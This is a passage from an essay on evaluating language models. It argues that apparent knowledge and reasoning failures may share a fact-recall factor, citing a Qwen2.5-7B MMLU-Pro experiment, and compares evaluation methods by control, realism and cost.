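Jullien and colleagues blame reasoning and Li and colleagues blame the retrieval of knowledge, but they may have found the same weakness. In the earlier formula, *k* was the chance that a model knows a fact. It is really a product of two chances: *s*, that the fact is stored somewhere in the weights, and *c*, that the model calls it to mind when it matters. For a question that needs one fact and one step of reasoning,

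score = *s* × *c* × *r*

Suppose *s* is 0.9, *c* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.8, so the model scores 50%. One tester quizzes the model on the facts, sees it score 90%, and concludes that most of its errors must be reasoning failures. Another supplies the facts, sees the score rise from 50% to 80%, and concludes that the main problem is knowledge. Both measurements are correct, but the first tester counts *c* as part of reasoning and the second counts it as part of knowledge.

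The best evidence that *c* matters comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics only and collected the facts it then used to answer MMLU-Pro questions. When quizzed on those facts, the original model did as well as the trained one (82.5% against 81.5%). But the original model scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given the trained model's facts and 59.0% when given its own. The mathematics training evidently taught the model little new science but made it better at bringing up useful facts. Some of the advantage could also come from conclusions included in the trained model's list of facts, as happened with the R-loops.

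Is choosing the right fact part of reasoning? A doctor who knows that metformin is dangerous for patients with failing kidneys, but prescribes it without considering the patient's kidneys, has shown poor judgement, and few people would call that ignorance. But a doctor who has forgotten the rule might make the same mistake, and might also recognise the rule if someone mentioned it.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* suggests extending step grading to legal questions using IRAC, the standard legal scheme of identifying the issue, stating the rule, applying it and concluding. This has not yet been tried by the researchers. Stating the rule takes knowledge, and applying it takes reasoning. Identifying the issue is harder to classify, because a lawyer has to know the law to see which facts matter and think about the case to see which law is relevant.

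An error counts as a reasoning failure only if the solver had every fact it needed. This is clear enough for facts in the prompt, but when a fact is stored in the solver's weights, the tester has to decide whether the solver "had" it, and should state that decision when reporting the result.

A tester can at least measure *c* separately by asking each question with no added facts, with the relevant facts mixed into a longer list, and with the relevant facts alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 59%, 65% and 69% on MMLU-Pro in roughly these conditions (the first included facts from its own reasoning). SynthWorlds likewise mixes irrelevant documents with the relevant ones. Picking facts from a list is much easier than searching everything a model has learned, so the difference between 65% and 69% probably understates how much accuracy a model loses by having to choose the relevant facts.

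### Control, realism and cost

Compared with tasks that have been stripped of background knowledge, these methods give up some control for realism.

| Method | Control over facts | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped tasks | High | Low | Writing a generator or rules |
| Fact probes | Moderate; recognising a fact is easier than recalling it | High | Writing probes for every question |
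| Supplied facts | Moderate; the list can contain hints | High | A strong model to write the lists, and extra test runs |
| Step grading | Low; the steps may not be the real ones | High | Several model calls for each answer |
| Demand ratings | Low for individual errors | High | Rating thousands of questions once |
| Internal measures | Low so far | High | Access to the model's weights |

Test designers have much more control over invented facts than over real ones. In the question about Mip the brimp, a program generated the facts and can check every step against them. For a medical question, someone has to decide which facts are necessary, and experts may disagree or overlook one. The cone problem shows that a list of necessary facts written by strong models can be wrong even in elementary calculus.

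In return, the questions resemble the work people want models to do. Familiar material can make reasoning easier, as it did with Wason's cards, so a model's performance on invented categories may not match its performance on patients. The probes and supplied facts keep the familiar material while changing what the model has to remember.

The effort required depends on what the tester already has. Anyone with a medical benchmark and access to a strong model can supply facts and rerun the benchmark in an afternoon, and ADeLe's ratings need to be done only once for each question. Internal measures are practical only for open models or a developer's own models, so a hospital comparing commercial products can't use them. The hospital could start by testing each product with and without its search tool. This takes little effort and would show how much of the shortfall the tool can remedy in practice,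 including whether the model looks up the patient's kidney function unprompted.
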